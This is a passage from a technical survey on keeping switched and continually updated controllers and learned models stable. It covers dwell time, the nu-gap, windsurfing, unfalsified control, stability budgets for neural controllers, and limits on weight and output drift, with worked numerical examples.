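| 5 | × 0.39 |

Five or more steps in a row under either matrix shrink any error by at least 37%, so every schedule that waits at least five steps between switches is stable. Engineers call this minimum wait the dwell time. A dwell time of four steps is just too short for this guarantee.

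Switching between two controllers can destabilise a plant that is stable with either one, as an example in Paxman and Vinnicombe's *Stability of Reset Switching Systems* shows. The plant is a lightly damped oscillator, and the controller acts as an extra spring that pushes it back towards the centre with a gain of either 2 or 4. If the stiffer spring takes over whenever the oscillator is furthest from the centre, and the softer one whenever it moves fastest, each swing is about 10% larger than the last, despite the damping. The first switch adds energy because the spring is fully stretched, while the second removes almost none because the spring is nearly slack.

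### Waiting between switches

Hespanha and Morse, in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, show that the wait only has to be long enough on average. They allow a few quick switches as long as the number in any period of length $t$ is at most

$$N_0 + \frac{t}{\tau}$$

Here $\tau$ is the average dwell time and $N_0$ allows for occasional bursts. To see how long $\tau$ must be, give each controller its own Lyapunov function, and suppose that each function shrinks at a rate of at least $c$ while its controller is active. At a switch, the new function may be up to $\mu$ times as large as the old one. After $N$ switches in time $t$, the current function is at most $\mu^N e^{-ct}$ times its starting value, so the state dies out if

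$$\tau > \frac{\ln \mu}{c}$$

With $\mu = 20$ and $c = 1$ per second, an average of just over three seconds between switches is enough.

This calculation assumes that every controller stabilises the plant. If one doesn't, a compulsory wait keeps it connected while the state grows. Hespanha and Morse warn that the state of a nonlinear plant may even become infinite before the wait ends.

They therefore analyse a rule without a timer, called hysteresis switching. Each controller has a model of the plant, and a supervisor scores each model by its recent prediction errors. The supervisor replaces the active controller only when the score of that controller's model is at least $1+h$ times the lowest score. For a linear plant that exactly matches one of $m$ models, this gives an average dwell time of at least $\ln(1+h)/(2\lambda m)$, where $\lambda$ sets how fast old errors lose weight. With $h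 = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.01$ per second, the guaranteed average is about four seconds for 5 candidates but only 0.4 seconds for 50. The guarantee is therefore of little use to a system that keeps producing new candidates. The dwell-time calculation has a similar weakness, because $\mu$ has to cover controllers that the system hasn't trained yet.

With linear controllers, engineers can also prevent instability through their choice of implementation, since the same controller can be implemented in several ways that differ only in their internal states. Paxman and Vinnicombe report an earlier result by Hespanha and Morse that a suitable choice keeps the system stable under any switching pattern. When Paxman and Vinnicombe applied a method of this kind to the oscillator, the same switching pattern no longer destabilised it, but the plant took more than 50 seconds to settle. It settled much faster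 when they reset the new controller's internal state at each switch to suit the plant's current state.

### How far a controller may move

An operator can make each controller change smaller instead of waiting longer between switches. *Safe adaptive controller changes based on reference model adjustments* (Lecchini, Lanzon and Anderson, 2003) calls a controller change safe if it comes with a guaranteed bound on the stability of the real closed loop, even though the designer has only an approximate model of the plant.

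To obtain such a bound, engineers compare the size of the change with the current loop's stability margin. They imagine disturbances entering at the controller's input and output, and find the largest factor by which the loop amplifies them. The margin is one divided by that factor. It lies between 0 and 1, and an unstable loop has a margin of 0. For controllers with one input and one output, the distance between the old controller $C_0$ and the new one $C_1$ at a given frequency is

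$$\kappa = \frac{|C_1-C_0|}{\sqrt{(1+|C_0|^2)(1+|C_1|^2)}}$$

The largest value over all frequencies is the ν-gap (nu-gap), or Vinnicombe metric, if the two frequency responses meet a condition on how they wind around a critical point. Otherwise, the ν-gap is 1, its maximum. If the ν-gap is smaller than the current margin, the new controller stabilises the plant, and the margin falls by no more than the ν-gap.

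The plant from the previous section with two extra lags of a tenth of a second becomes unstable at a gain of about 24. With a gain of 1, the loop has a margin of 0.63, so the rule permits raising the gain to as much as about 9.6. This is well below the real limit because the rule doesn't use the plant's equation and must hold for every plant with the same margin. An operator can go further by making two moves and measuring the margin again in between. After a first move to a gain of 5, the margin is 0.12, which permits a second move to about 13.

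Without the plant's equation, the operator must estimate the margin from a model. Lecchini and colleagues assume a known bound $\varepsilon$ on the model's error in reproducing the current closed loop, as a fraction of the model's margin. The designer picks the fraction $\alpha$ of the margin that the change may use up. The new controller must stabilise the model and lie within $(\alpha-\varepsilon)$ times the model's margin of the current controller. For example, if the model's margin is 0.5, $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and $\alpha$ is 0.7, the controller may move a distance of 0.25 and will keep a margin of at least 0.15. If $\varepsilon$ is as large as $\alpha$, the method permits no change.

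If the best controller for the model is too far from the current one, Lecchini and colleagues move only part of the way towards it. They blend the current closed-loop response with the desired one and calculate the controller that would produce the blend. Averaging the two controllers' coefficients instead might give a controller that doesn't stabilise the system. When the limit on how far they can move allows no more progress, they collect new data and fit a new model.

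In their simulation, the ideal controller exceeded the safety limit at all but low frequencies, but an intermediate controller stayed within it. They note that the method guarantees better performance only on the model. The operator has to test whether the real plant also performs better.

The ν-gap can also measure the distance between a model and the real plant. If this distance is at most $\beta$, every controller whose margin on the model exceeds $\beta$ will stabilise the real plant. Calculating it normally requires the plant's equation, but Guerrero, Sandberg and Rojas (2026), in *Data-Driven Estimation of Vinnicombe metric*, estimate it from experiments. They apply the same input to the plant and the model and compare the outputs at each frequency. They then reshape the input to put more power where the two differ most, and repeat. They check the winding condition separately, using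 data from the early experiments. In simulations that included gas turbines for power stations, the estimates closely matched those of standard software given both systems' equations. The method requires a linear plant with one input and one output, and an operator who is free to run the experiments.

### Windsurfing

The windsurfer approach, which Anderson and Kosut introduced in 1991, turns small changes into a complete procedure for adapting a controller. It starts with a slow, undemanding loop and gradually raises the bandwidth, the range of frequencies to which the loop responds. Dehghani, Lanzon and Anderson (2004), in *The Windsurfer Approach to Iterative Control and Identification Using an H∞ Algorithm*, set out a version with explicit stopping rules:

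1. Fit a model to data from the current closed loop.
2. Choose a target bandwidth about a tenth of the frequency of the plant's first prominent feature, such as a resonance.
3. Design a controller that reaches this target on the model without amplifying disturbances too much.
4. If the design meets its limits and the real loop still behaves like the modelled one, raise the target by 10% and design again.
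5. Otherwise, discard the latest controller and fit a new model. Stop if the new model permits no further increase.

One test used a simulated robot arm with three resonances, starting at a bandwidth of 0.1 radians per second. The first model was good enough until the target bandwidth reached 1.0, when the mismatch between the real and modelled loops exceeded its starting value. A second model allowed a bandwidth of 8.2, and a third allowed 11.2. Refitting the model again didn't help, because any faster controller would have broken the design limits.

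An earlier version of the method had reached a slightly higher bandwidth of 12 on the same arm, but its model was no longer reliable at that speed. The real and modelled tracking responses differed by up to 0.57, compared with about 0.1 for the new version.

The procedure takes about 50 increases of 10% to get from 0.1 to 11.2, and any of them might follow a change in the plant that the model doesn't reflect. Outside a simulation, the operator can measure the mismatch in step 4 only with the new controller connected, so the check comes after adoption. The small step limits the harm if the result is bad.

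### Ruling out controllers from recorded data

Recorded data can rule out some candidate controllers without connecting them to the plant. Unfalsified control, which Safonov and Tsao developed in the 1990s, does this without a model of the plant. Jun and Safonov's *Controller Parameter Adaptation Algorithm Using Unfalsified Control Theory and Gradient Method* explains that a controller is falsified if the recorded data are enough to deduce that it would have violated the performance specification, and unfalsified otherwise.

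The method first asks which command would have led the candidate to produce exactly the recorded input. For a controller that multiplies the tracking error by a gain $K$, this "fictitious reference" is

$$\tilde r = y + \frac{u}{K}$$

where $u$ is the recorded input and $y$ the recorded output. Suppose the input stayed at 2 and the output at 1. With a gain of 4, the command would have been 1.5, and the output would have fallen short by a third. With a gain of 1, the command would have been 3 and the shortfall two thirds. If the specification allows a shortfall of at most half, the record rules out the gain of 1, even if that controller has never run.

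A gain of 1,000 would also pass, with a shortfall of only 0.2%. Small lags in the plant would make the loop unstable at that gain, but a quiet record can't show this. An unfalsified controller is therefore only one that the data have not yet ruled out, and Jun and Safonov accept that the method supports no claims about future stability.

Their version changes the gain continuously, but only while the data violate the specification. In two simulations of the same plant, both starting from a gain of 0.1, the gain settled at 2.77 when the specification limited the current error and at about 177 when it limited the accumulated error. A new disturbance could restart the adaptation in either case.

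Dehghani, Anderson and Lanzon (2007), in *Unfalsified Adaptive Control*, warn that the method may connect a controller that destabilises the plant. In their example, the switching rule does this repeatedly, and the signals grow to an unacceptable size before the plant settles. Proofs show that a suitable rule must eventually find a stabilising controller if the candidates include one, but they don't rule out such growth beforehand.

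Later methods require positive evidence of stability before the switch. *Validating Controllers for Internal Stability Utilizing Closed-Loop Data* (Dehghani, Lecchini-Visintini and colleagues, 2009) uses limited and possibly noisy measurements from the current stable loop to verify that a proposed controller will stabilise the unknown plant. *Safe LPV Controller Switching* (Trangbaek) extends an existing test of this kind to plants and controllers whose behaviour varies with a parameter, and shows how to allow for uncertainty in the model. These tests are better than falsification for deciding whether to accept a controller, because a lack of evidence counts against the candidate. They still assume a plant and a controller much simpler than a general neural network.

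### A budget for neural controllers

*Stability-Preserving Online Adaptation of Neural Closed-loop Maps* (Saccani, Furieri and Ferrari-Trecate, 2026) proves a switching rule for nonlinear plants and certain neural controllers. The controller contains a model of the plant. At each step, it subtracts the model's prediction from the measured state and treats the difference as a disturbance. A neural network then turns the history of disturbances into the next input. If the model is exact, the calculated disturbance doesn't depend on the controller's actions, so the network isn't part of a feedback loop and any stable network keeps a stable plant stable.

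Replacing the network during operation can still cause trouble. The new network starts with an empty memory and receives the plant's current state as its first disturbance, so taking over in a large state has the same effect as a sudden shock. The theorem therefore allows network $i$ to take over only if the state $x$ is small enough:

$$|x| \le \frac{r_i}{\gamma_P(\gamma_i+1)}$$

Here $\gamma_P$ and $\gamma_i$ are the gains of the plant and the new network, where a system's gain is the largest factor by which it can amplify its input. The budget $r_i$ limits how much the switch may add to the plant's later movement. With a plant gain of 2, a network gain of 4 and a budget of 0.5, the new network may take over when the state is at most $0.5/(2\times5)=0.05$. If the network's gain is only 1.5, the threshold rises to 0.1, so a network with a lower gain can take over sooner.

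The proof follows the plant from one update to the next. Let $\|w\|$ be the total size of the disturbances over that period, and $\|u\|$ and $\|x\|$ the total sizes of the inputs and states. The definitions of the two gains give

$$\|u\|\le\gamma_i\,(|x|+\|w\|),\qquad \|x\|\le\gamma_P\,(|x|+\|u\|+\|w\|)$$

where $|x|$ is the size of the state at the switch. Substituting the first inequality into the second gives

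$$\|x\| \le \gamma_P(\gamma_i+1)\,(|x|+\|w\|) \le r_i + C\|w\|$$

The last step uses the threshold. All the networks must share an upper limit $\bar\gamma$ on their gains, and $C = \gamma_P(\bar\gamma+1)$. Each switch therefore adds at most its budget, and we still have to check that the sum of the budgets is finite.

The condition on the budgets depends on how we measure size. If size means the square root of the sum of squares, the squares of the budgets must have a finite sum, as they do for 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on. If the disturbances also have a finite total size, the state goes to zero however many updates take place. This resembles the lifetime error budget for statistical tests and has a similar drawback. In the example with a network gain of 4, the threshold for the tenth update is about 0.0001, and even slight noise might keep the plant's state above that.

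If size means the largest value reached, the budgets only have to stay below a fixed limit, and the disturbances may continue forever. With a constant budget of 0.5, $C=10$ and disturbances of at most 0.01, the state never exceeds 0.6 after the first update. The operator can keep updating indefinitely, but the theorem no longer shows that the state goes to zero.

Saccani and colleagues give two ways to apply the theorem. In the first, the system attempts an update at fixed times and uses the current state to calculate the maximum gain allowed for the new network. With a plant gain of 2 and a budget of 0.5, a state of 0.1 allows a gain of up to 1.5, while a state of 0.25 allows none, so the system keeps the current network. In the second, the designer fixes the maximum gain in advance and the system waits to update until the state is small enough.

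Neither method requires a minimum dwell time. The two matrices from the start of this section show why a limit on the state can replace one. Neither matrix can enlarge an error to more than about 2.1 times its size at the switch. If a switch is allowed only when the error is below 0.05, the error never exceeds about 0.11. Alternating at every step would soon push the error above 0.05, and the system would then have to stay with one matrix until the error had shrunk below that limit.

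The designer can choose the budgets from a simulation of the original controller, making them larger when the simulated state is large and then letting them fade. Training of each new network can stop early without affecting the stability guarantee, because the proof depends on the network's gain and not on how well it performs. A half-trained network may still control the system poorly.

### What the simulations tested

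Saccani and colleagues first simulated two robots that had to pass through a narrow valley without hitting each other or the walls. A simple feedback controller already kept both robots stable, and the neural network adjusted their paths. The system attempted an update every two steps, planning 25 steps ahead with three samples of possible disturbances. They compared this system with a network trained in advance for the whole 100-step task and then left unchanged.

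Over 50 runs, updating lowered the average cost by 35.1%. The cost combined distance from the target, control effort and penalties for coming too close to obstacles. When two sudden pushes disturbed the robots, the reduction was 40.3%.

In a second task, one robot followed a circle while avoiding two moving obstacles. The system attempted an update at every step and stopped training after 100 rounds. Over 50 runs, its cost was lower and varied less than that of either a fixed network or a planner that recalculated a fixed sequence of inputs at each step.

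These results are good evidence that updating helps when conditions change, but the argument for the budget depends on the proof. No comparison updated the same network without the budget, so the results don't show how much the budget reduces performance or how often unrestricted switching causes instability in practice.

### Which learned policies qualify

First, the plant must be stable, either by itself or with a basic controller. The designer also needs an upper bound on the plant's gain. An overestimate is safe but makes updates rarer. For the simulated robots, Saccani and colleagues calculated the bound from the weakest friction the robots could experience.

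The network's gain also needs a known upper bound. Saccani and colleagues use a recurrent equilibrium network, a type of network with memory that is built to keep its gain within a chosen bound whatever values its weights take. A few other designs do the same. Ordinary training doesn't provide such a bound, and testing a network on many inputs gives only a lower bound on its gain.

Even a known gain isn't enough if the network maps the plant's state directly to an action. Suppose the state follows

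$$x_t = 0.5x_{t-1} + u_{t-1} + w_t$$

This plant is stable and has a gain of 2. The policy $u = 0.6x$ has a gain of only 0.6, but it makes the state grow by 10% at every step. The theorem concerns the gain from disturbances to inputs, which for a policy of this kind depends on the whole closed loop.

The last condition is that the model must be accurate, because the controller uses it to calculate the disturbances. Suppose the actuator in this plant is 30% stronger than the model assumes. The controller counts 30% of its own previous input as a disturbance. If the network multiplies each disturbance by −4, each input contains −1.2 times the one before, and the inputs grow without limit. A multiplier of −1.5 reduces that factor to −0.45, so the loop is stable. Both controllers would satisfy the theorem if the model were exact. Saccani and colleagues leave safety margins for an inaccurate model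 to later research, so the operator has to check the model separately and allow for its errors.

A suitable application would be a machine that a conventional controller already stabilises, with a gain-limited network added to improve its performance. The designer would also need a good model of the machine, one that stays valid as the machine wears.

The quadrotor controller described at the start doesn't meet these conditions. Its updates change the model itself, while the theorem assumes that the model is fixed and correct and that only the network changes. Its policy also has no certified gain from disturbances to commands. A designer could put a gain-limited network on top of a stabilising autopilot, but an unfamiliar payload would still make the model inaccurate, and that is when adaptation is most useful.

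The theorem doesn't apply to the intrusion detector or the language model either. Neither has a known plant gain, or a state whose return towards zero would indicate a safe moment to switch. Limits on their updates have to be based on measurements of how much their behaviour has changed.

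## How can drift be bounded without a stability proof?

Without a stability proof, an operator can still limit how far updates move the model from a version that worked. The limit may apply to the weights, the outputs, or the set of models that training can reach. None of these guarantees stability by itself, because a small change in a controller can have a large effect after many steps.

### What a small change guarantees

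Suppose an updated policy's action never differs from the reference policy's action by more than 0.02, and a difference in the action moves the plant's state by the same amount. Let $d_t$ be the distance after $t$ steps between the state under the updated policy and the state under the reference. If the reference loop multiplies any existing distance by at most $q$ per step, then

$$d_{t+1} \le q\,d_t + 0.02$$

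With $q = 0.9$, old differences fade as new ones arrive, and the distance never exceeds $0.02/(1-0.9) = 0.2$. With $q = 1.1$, old differences grow, and the bound is 0.32 after 10 steps and about 23 after 50.

A limit on actions is therefore useful if the loop is contracting, meaning differences shrink, or if the task ends after a few steps. It can also be enough if a backup controller takes over in time. With $q = 1.1$, the bound stays below 1 for 18 steps, so a backup that can recover from a distance of 1 has 18 steps to take over.

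In robots, a conventional controller underneath the network often makes the loop contracting. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes this arrangement, in which the policy outputs target positions and a low-level controller tracks them.

The limit on actions has to hold in every state the updated policy reaches. Suppose the plant adds each action $u$ to its state $x$. The reference policy is $u = -0.1x$, which shrinks the state by 10% per step, and the candidate is $u = +0.1x$, which enlarges it by 10%. Within 0.1 of the target, the two actions differ by at most 0.02, so the candidate would pass a test on those states. But an initial error of 0.001 exceeds 0.1 after 49 steps and reaches about 14 after 100. The calculation with $q = 0.9$ allows distances of up to 0.2, so the operator would have to check actions out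 to that distance, where this candidate breaks the limit.

Policies that learn by imitation have the same weakness. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that their errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even when the system is contracting both on its own and under the expert's control.

### Limits per update and limits from an anchor

If each update may move the model a distance $e$ from the previous version, the model can end up as far as $Ne$ from the first version after $N$ updates. Anchoring the limit to one fixed version keeps the total drift from that version to at most $e$. An anchored limit of 0.1 would have kept the toy detector's threshold at 9.9 or above.

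The build-up can be even faster when the limit uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a common measure of the difference between two probability distributions $p$ and $q$:

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical, and it is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. For small changes, it grows with the square of the change. Suppose a policy chooses a torque at random around an average, with a standard deviation of 1. Moving the average by 0.1 gives a divergence of 0.005 nats. Ten such moves in the same direction give 0.5 nats, which is ten times the sum of the separate divergences.

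*SafeAnchor* (2026) shows safety losses accumulating as the language model Llama-2-7B-Chat is adapted to three subject areas in turn. Each step used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on to the weights. The model's safety score fell from 91.4 to 78.3, then 61.5, then 43.6. A method that restricted the training gradients halved the loss to about 8 points per adaptation, but the score still fell 24 points over all three. With the paper's own method, which targets safety behaviour directly, the final score was 85.2.

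An anchored limit is easy to apply to the quadrotor because its corrections all start at zero and the designer can cap their size. However, a model at the edge of the permitted region can learn nothing more in that direction, even if the plant has changed and the old behaviour is now wrong. Moving the anchor after a certified improvement, as Ma and Wu do with their reference versions, allows more learning but also more total drift.

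### Limits on the size of a weight change

The simplest limits apply to the weights. Gradient clipping shortens any gradient that exceeds a set length. With a maximum length of 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.1, no step moves the weights by more than 0.05, but a thousand steps can still move them by 50. A trust region restricts each update to models near the current one. Distance is measured between weights or, in many reinforcement-learning methods, by the KL divergence between outputs. The region is usually re-centered on the model after each update, so it also limits each update but not the total drift.

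*Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) measures change from a fixed base model. For each block of weights, it limits the overall size of the change, the rank of the change, or the number of weights that differ. Only the size limit restricts how far the model can move from the base, because a change of rank one or a change to a single weight can be any size.

Even a strict limit on size is weak evidence about behaviour. If each of 20 layers multiplies its input by 1 and an update raises every multiplier to 1.05, the output grows by a factor of 2.65. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a related point about a single layer with weights $W$ and input $h$. To first order, an update changes the layer's result by

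$$\Delta W\,h + W\,\Delta h$$

A small $\Delta W$ controls the first term, but changes in earlier layers can still make $\Delta h$ large. Training could instead keep $\Delta h$ near zero on a set of reference inputs, but $\Delta W$ could still alter the response to other inputs. The paper therefore restricts both $\Delta W$ and $\Delta h$. In the self-trained language models that Luo and colleagues studied, runs whose weights moved farther were not always more damaged.

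### Clipping in a simulated oscillator

Lippi (2026), in *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, tested clipping on a simple model of an exoskeleton joint. The joint's position $x$ follows

$$x_{k+1} = 1.05\,x_k + 0.15\,x_k^3 + u_k + w_k$$

where $u$ is the control input and $w$ is random noise. A conventional controller stays on throughout, and a network with eight hidden neurons adds a correction. The network first trains on movements of about 0.3, for which the cubic term is only about 0.004, so the data barely reveal it. The joint then has to follow much larger movements. With the network's weights frozen, 64 of 100 simulations diverged.

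Lippi then let the network keep learning and derived a condition on the learning rate $\eta$:

$$\eta < \frac{2}{L}$$

Here $L$ is the greatest curvature of the loss as the weights vary. For a single weight with error $z$ and loss $Lz^2/2$, one gradient step at learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the error by $1-\eta L$. With $L = 4$, a rate of 0.25 removes the error in one step, while a rate of 0.75 doubles it and reverses its sign.

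The proof also requires the conventional controller to make the loop contracting for any fixed weights, and it evaluates the loss after the plant has settled. Lippi writes that computing $L$ during operation is intractable. Bounding $L$ and verifying contraction over this oscillator's whole operating range is also intractable. In the experiments, he therefore clips the gradient to a maximum length of 0.5, which he describes as a heuristic.

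| Controller | Mean squared tracking error |
|---|---|
| Conventional controller alone | 0.204 |
| With a frozen network | 0.122 |
| With a learning network and clipping | 0.0044 |
| With a network that learns too slowly | 0.710 |
| With a fast-learning network and no clipping | 19.3 |

The table covers only the 36 simulations in which the frozen network stayed stable, so it makes the frozen network look better than it was. An error of 19.3 corresponds to a typical distance of 4.4 from the target. The simulated joint has stops at ±5, so the error could hardly grow further, and it might have been much larger on a machine without stops. The unclipped network also had a high learning rate of 0.50, which may account for part of the difference.

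Clipping the gradient can bound the error even though the learning rate still violates the stability condition. In the one-weight example with a rate of 0.75, an initial error of 0.2 exceeds 200 after ten steps without clipping. With the gradient clipped at 0.5, the error alternates between 0.2 and −0.175 forever. This oscillation may be acceptable if the conventional controller can absorb it.

In a separate comparison, a classical adaptive controller, which has a stability theory, had an error of 0.0062 on the same task. The network's advantage over it was therefore small, at least on a plant this simple.

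### Certified regions of weight space

A stronger limit on weights is based on the behaviour the operator wants to keep. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) look for a region around the current weights in which every model meets a stated requirement, such as 90% accuracy on an old task. Any training method can then be used to update the model, as long as the system moves the updated weights back into the region.

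The region is usually a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each weight. Suppose that after any update, the toy detector must still flag an attack with both counters at 12 and must not flag a harmless connection with both at 8. The detector starts at $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0$ with a fixed threshold of 10. If each weight may move by up to $a$, the attack's lowest possible score is $12 - 24a$ and the harmless connection's highest is $8 + 16a$. Neither verdict changes if $a$ is below $1/12$, or about 0.083.

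This box excludes many good models. Because the counters are equal, the verdicts depend only on $w_1 + w_2$, and any sum between 0.83 and 1.25 is acceptable. Swapping the weights would be harmless, but a box that contained both the original and the swapped weights would also contain $w_1 = w_2 = 0$, a model that flags nothing.

For a network, the procedure has these steps:

1. For each test case, calculate the lowest and highest value that each layer's outputs could take for any weights in the box, and carry these ranges through to the final layer.
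2. Count the case as correct only if the right class would win with its own score at the bottom of its range and every other score at the top.
3. Enlarge the box by gradient ascent, with a penalty that rises whenever the guaranteed performance falls below the requirement. This step uses a smooth substitute for accuracy, because accuracy itself has no useful gradient.
4. Save several boxes along the way and calculate the guaranteed accuracy of each.
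5. Train on the new task, and after every step move any weight outside the chosen box back to its nearest limit.
6. Compute a box for the new task and keep only its overlap with the earlier ones.

Calculating the ranges takes at most four times as much computation as running the network normally. A guarantee calculated on a finite set of test cases needs an allowance for chance. With 1,000 cases and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives an allowance of 3.9 percentage points, so a guaranteed 90% on the sample becomes 86.1% on the population. The cases must be independent of both the training and the choice of box.

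The guarantee can block a lot of learning. In one experiment, a small network learned to recognise pairs of handwritten digits, one pair after another, without being told which pair an image came from. Training inside an ordinary box gave only 20% accuracy on the second pair. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues then used some data from the second pair to freeze 82.5% of the weights and make the box as wide as possible for the rest, which raised accuracy to 73%. Without that data, their best result was 39%. An operator who doesn't know what the model will have to learn next can't choose the box as well.

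A larger box isn't always more useful. The boxes kept growing as the search continued, but those that allowed the most learning appeared early. The search tended to widen the limits on weights that had little effect and leave the important ones almost no room to change.

The calculated ranges also become looser with depth, because uncertainty from the early layers accumulates. In a deep network, this can effectively freeze the early layers. In their image experiments with a larger network, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained and certified only the classifier at the end. In their language experiments, they certified a linear classifier on top of a fixed language model. These experiments therefore do not show whether the method works when a language model changes its internal weights, as in Tandon and colleagues' design.

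### A certified region for a policy

A guarantee on separate test cases does not ensure safety in closed loop, because an updated policy may reach states outside the test set. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) avoids this problem in small simulated worlds by listing every state in which some action is unsafe. It then computes a range for each weight so that the policy's preferred action is safe in all of these states as long as every weight stays within its range. An updated policy within these ranges therefore never chooses an unsafe action in the old task, whatever route it takes.

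The calculation uses the total probability that the policy assigns to safe actions. If a state has three safe actions and their total probability is above three quarters, the most likely action is safe. At least one safe action then has a probability above one quarter, while the unsafe actions together have less than one quarter.

Anisimov and colleagues trained a policy to cross a simulated frozen lake and then moved the holes. They compared their method, the certified box, with ordinary training and with elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights that were important for the old task. With all three methods, the policy learned to cross the new lake every time. Back on the old lake, it avoided the holes in 10% of episodes after ordinary training, 60% with the penalty, and 100% with the box. The box is a fixed limit, so a strong reward cannot override it as it can a penalty.

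In the other test world, where the policy had to collect good apples and avoid poisoned ones, all three methods had perfectly safe episodes on the old task, so the guarantee made no visible difference. On larger frozen lakes, the certified policy did slightly worse on the new task.

The method requires a finite list of states, a correct label for every unsafe action, and a policy that always takes its most likely action. A quadrotor's state varies continuously, so listing its states would require dividing them into a grid. The guarantee covers only the old task's hazards. The box also might contain no policy that performs the new task well.

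### Divergence budgets

For larger models, it is more practical to compare the outputs of two versions on chosen inputs. Hoy and Celik (2025), in *STABLE*, did this with Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model that learned from eight question-answering items in turn. Each item produced a LoRA update. Questions about earlier items served as an anchor set, and the acceptance test used one of three measures on them:

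- the fall in the share of correct answers
- the fall in the model's confidence in its own answers, in bits per token
- the KL divergence from the model before the update, in bits per token

If an update exceeded its budget, the system searched for the largest fraction of the update, down to a tenth, that would stay within the budget. If none did, it rejected the update. The first update had no limit. The table shows averages over 12 runs, except for the rejections, which are totals out of 84.

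| Measure and budget | Change in accuracy, in points | Updates rejected | Final divergence from the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, 7 points | +5.0 | 0 | 1.39 |
| Confidence, 0.08 bits | +2.7 | 0 | 1.35 |
| KL divergence, 0.7 bits | +1.9 | 9 | 1.56 |
| KL divergence, 0.5 bits | −2.5 | 17 | 1.46 |

Although each gated update had a budget of 0.7 bits, the final model was 1.56 bits from the original. Tightening the budget to 0.5 bits barely reduced this distance, but it nearly doubled the rejections and turned a small gain into a loss. An anchored budget, measured from the original model, would have limited the total drift directly.

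The ranking of the measures is uncertain because the standard error on each item's accuracy was roughly 5 to 10 points, and because Hoy and Celik tried two budgets for each measure and highlighted the better result. Their tables don't include a model that merged every update without a test, so the tables don't show how much forgetting the tests prevented.

A limit on divergence implies a limit on lost performance. *TMS* (2026) proves that if scores lie between 0 and 1, the average score on a task changes by at most the average of $\sqrt{2D}$, where $D$ is the divergence from the original model on each prompt. If $D$ is 0.02 nats on every prompt, the bound is 0.2. If $D$ is above 0.5 on every prompt, the bound is uninformative because it exceeds 1, the largest possible change in score.

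The divergence has to be measured on data that exercise the behaviour the operator wants to protect. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) bounds the loss on an old task by the divergence on that task's own data. Limiting the divergence on new data helps only if the new data resemble the old. An intrusion detector could match its predecessor on all of this week's traffic and still no longer recognise an attack that didn't occur this week.

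Divergence on the training data is unreliable even as a rough warning of forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that larger divergences were associated with more forgetting on one dataset but often with less on another, though each comparison had only six data points. Much of a divergence may also be intended, since a model that has learned new facts should answer some questions differently.

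### Held-out anchors

Ariq and Shahid keep some past inputs, called anchors, out of training and limit how much an update can change the model's outputs on them. The limit applies to the worst anchor instead of the average, so many small changes can't mask a large one. Their system compares the incumbent model with blends of the incumbent and the candidate, in steps of 5%. Among the blends that stay within the limit on every anchor, it adopts the one with the largest share of the candidate. The comparison needs no labels because it uses only the models' outputs.

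The test used a classifier that recognises activities such as walking from a phone's motion sensors, with data arriving from five groups of people, one group after another. Forgetting is the average drop from the classifier's best earlier accuracy on each group.

| Budget for the worst anchor, in nats | Final accuracy | Forgetting, in points |
|---|---|---|
| No updates after the first group | 84.42% | 0.00 |
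| 0.02 | 86.17% | 0.02 |
| 0.05 | 88.48% | 0.00 |
| No limit | 93.04% | 1.01 |

The budget of 0.05 prevented about one point of forgetting but gave up more than half of the improvement available from updating. Mixing old examples into the training data did better here, with 93.17% accuracy and 0.85 points of forgetting. A limit this strict makes sense only if changes to old behaviour cause harm that average accuracy doesn't measure.

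Between anchors, the guarantee depends on two further quantities. If every protected input lies within a distance $\rho$ of some anchor, and the divergence changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, then the divergence is at most

$$\varepsilon + L\rho$$

for a budget $\varepsilon$. Here $L$ describes how sharply the divergence varies between inputs, not the curvature in Lippi's condition. Ariq and Shahid estimated neither quantity in their experiment, so its results cover only the anchors themselves.

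Random anchors can easily miss rare cases. The system stores at most 1,280 anchors. If one kind of input makes up a thousandth of the data, 1,280 random anchors have a 28% chance of containing no example of it. If it makes up one ten-thousandth, the chance is 88%. The operator therefore has to add examples of known hazards deliberately, but can't do this for hazards that nobody has thought of.

Long tasks weaken the guarantee further. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the divergence is at most $\kappa$ in every state the old policy can reach, the average reward per step over $H$ steps changes by at most $\sqrt{H\kappa/2}$. With $\kappa = 0.05$, this bound is 0.16 for one step but reaches 1 at 40 steps, where it no longer rules out any change. Unlike the calculation at the start of this section, the bound does not account for any tendency of the loop to correct deviations.

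### A limit on every output

A system can avoid gaps between anchors by checking each output before returning it. *Reference-Tail Trust* (Khalili Sadaghiani and Nunez-Yanez, 2026) requires the updated model to give every class at least a fraction $e^{-h}$ of the probability that the incumbent gives it. If the system can't certify this for the updated model's outputs on a call, it returns the incumbent's outputs instead. With $h = 0.1$, a class to which the incumbent gives 80% must keep at least 72.4%, and the prediction loss can't exceed the incumbent's by more than 0.1 nats, whichever class is correct.

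The limit also restricts improvement. If the incumbent assigns the correct class a probability of only 1%, the other classes must keep about nine tenths of their 99%, so the correct class can rise to at most about 10%. An intrusion detector with this limit could not correct a confident mistake about a new attack. Repeated updates don't loosen the limit as long as the incumbent stays fixed.

Khalili Sadaghiani and Nunez-Yanez applied the method to networks that classify items using the links between them, such as papers that cite one another. On a large set of papers, the method reduced the loss by 0.0065 nats per call, a relative increase of about 0.65% in the probability of the correct class. Each call took 1.42 times as long as running the incumbent once. A simpler corrector, which adjusted only the final output under the same limit, reduced the loss by 0.0056 nats and took 1.25 times as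 long. Any output that meets the limit is a blend that includes the incumbent's prediction, so an operator can get the same protection by blending two models' outputs, though this usually means running both.

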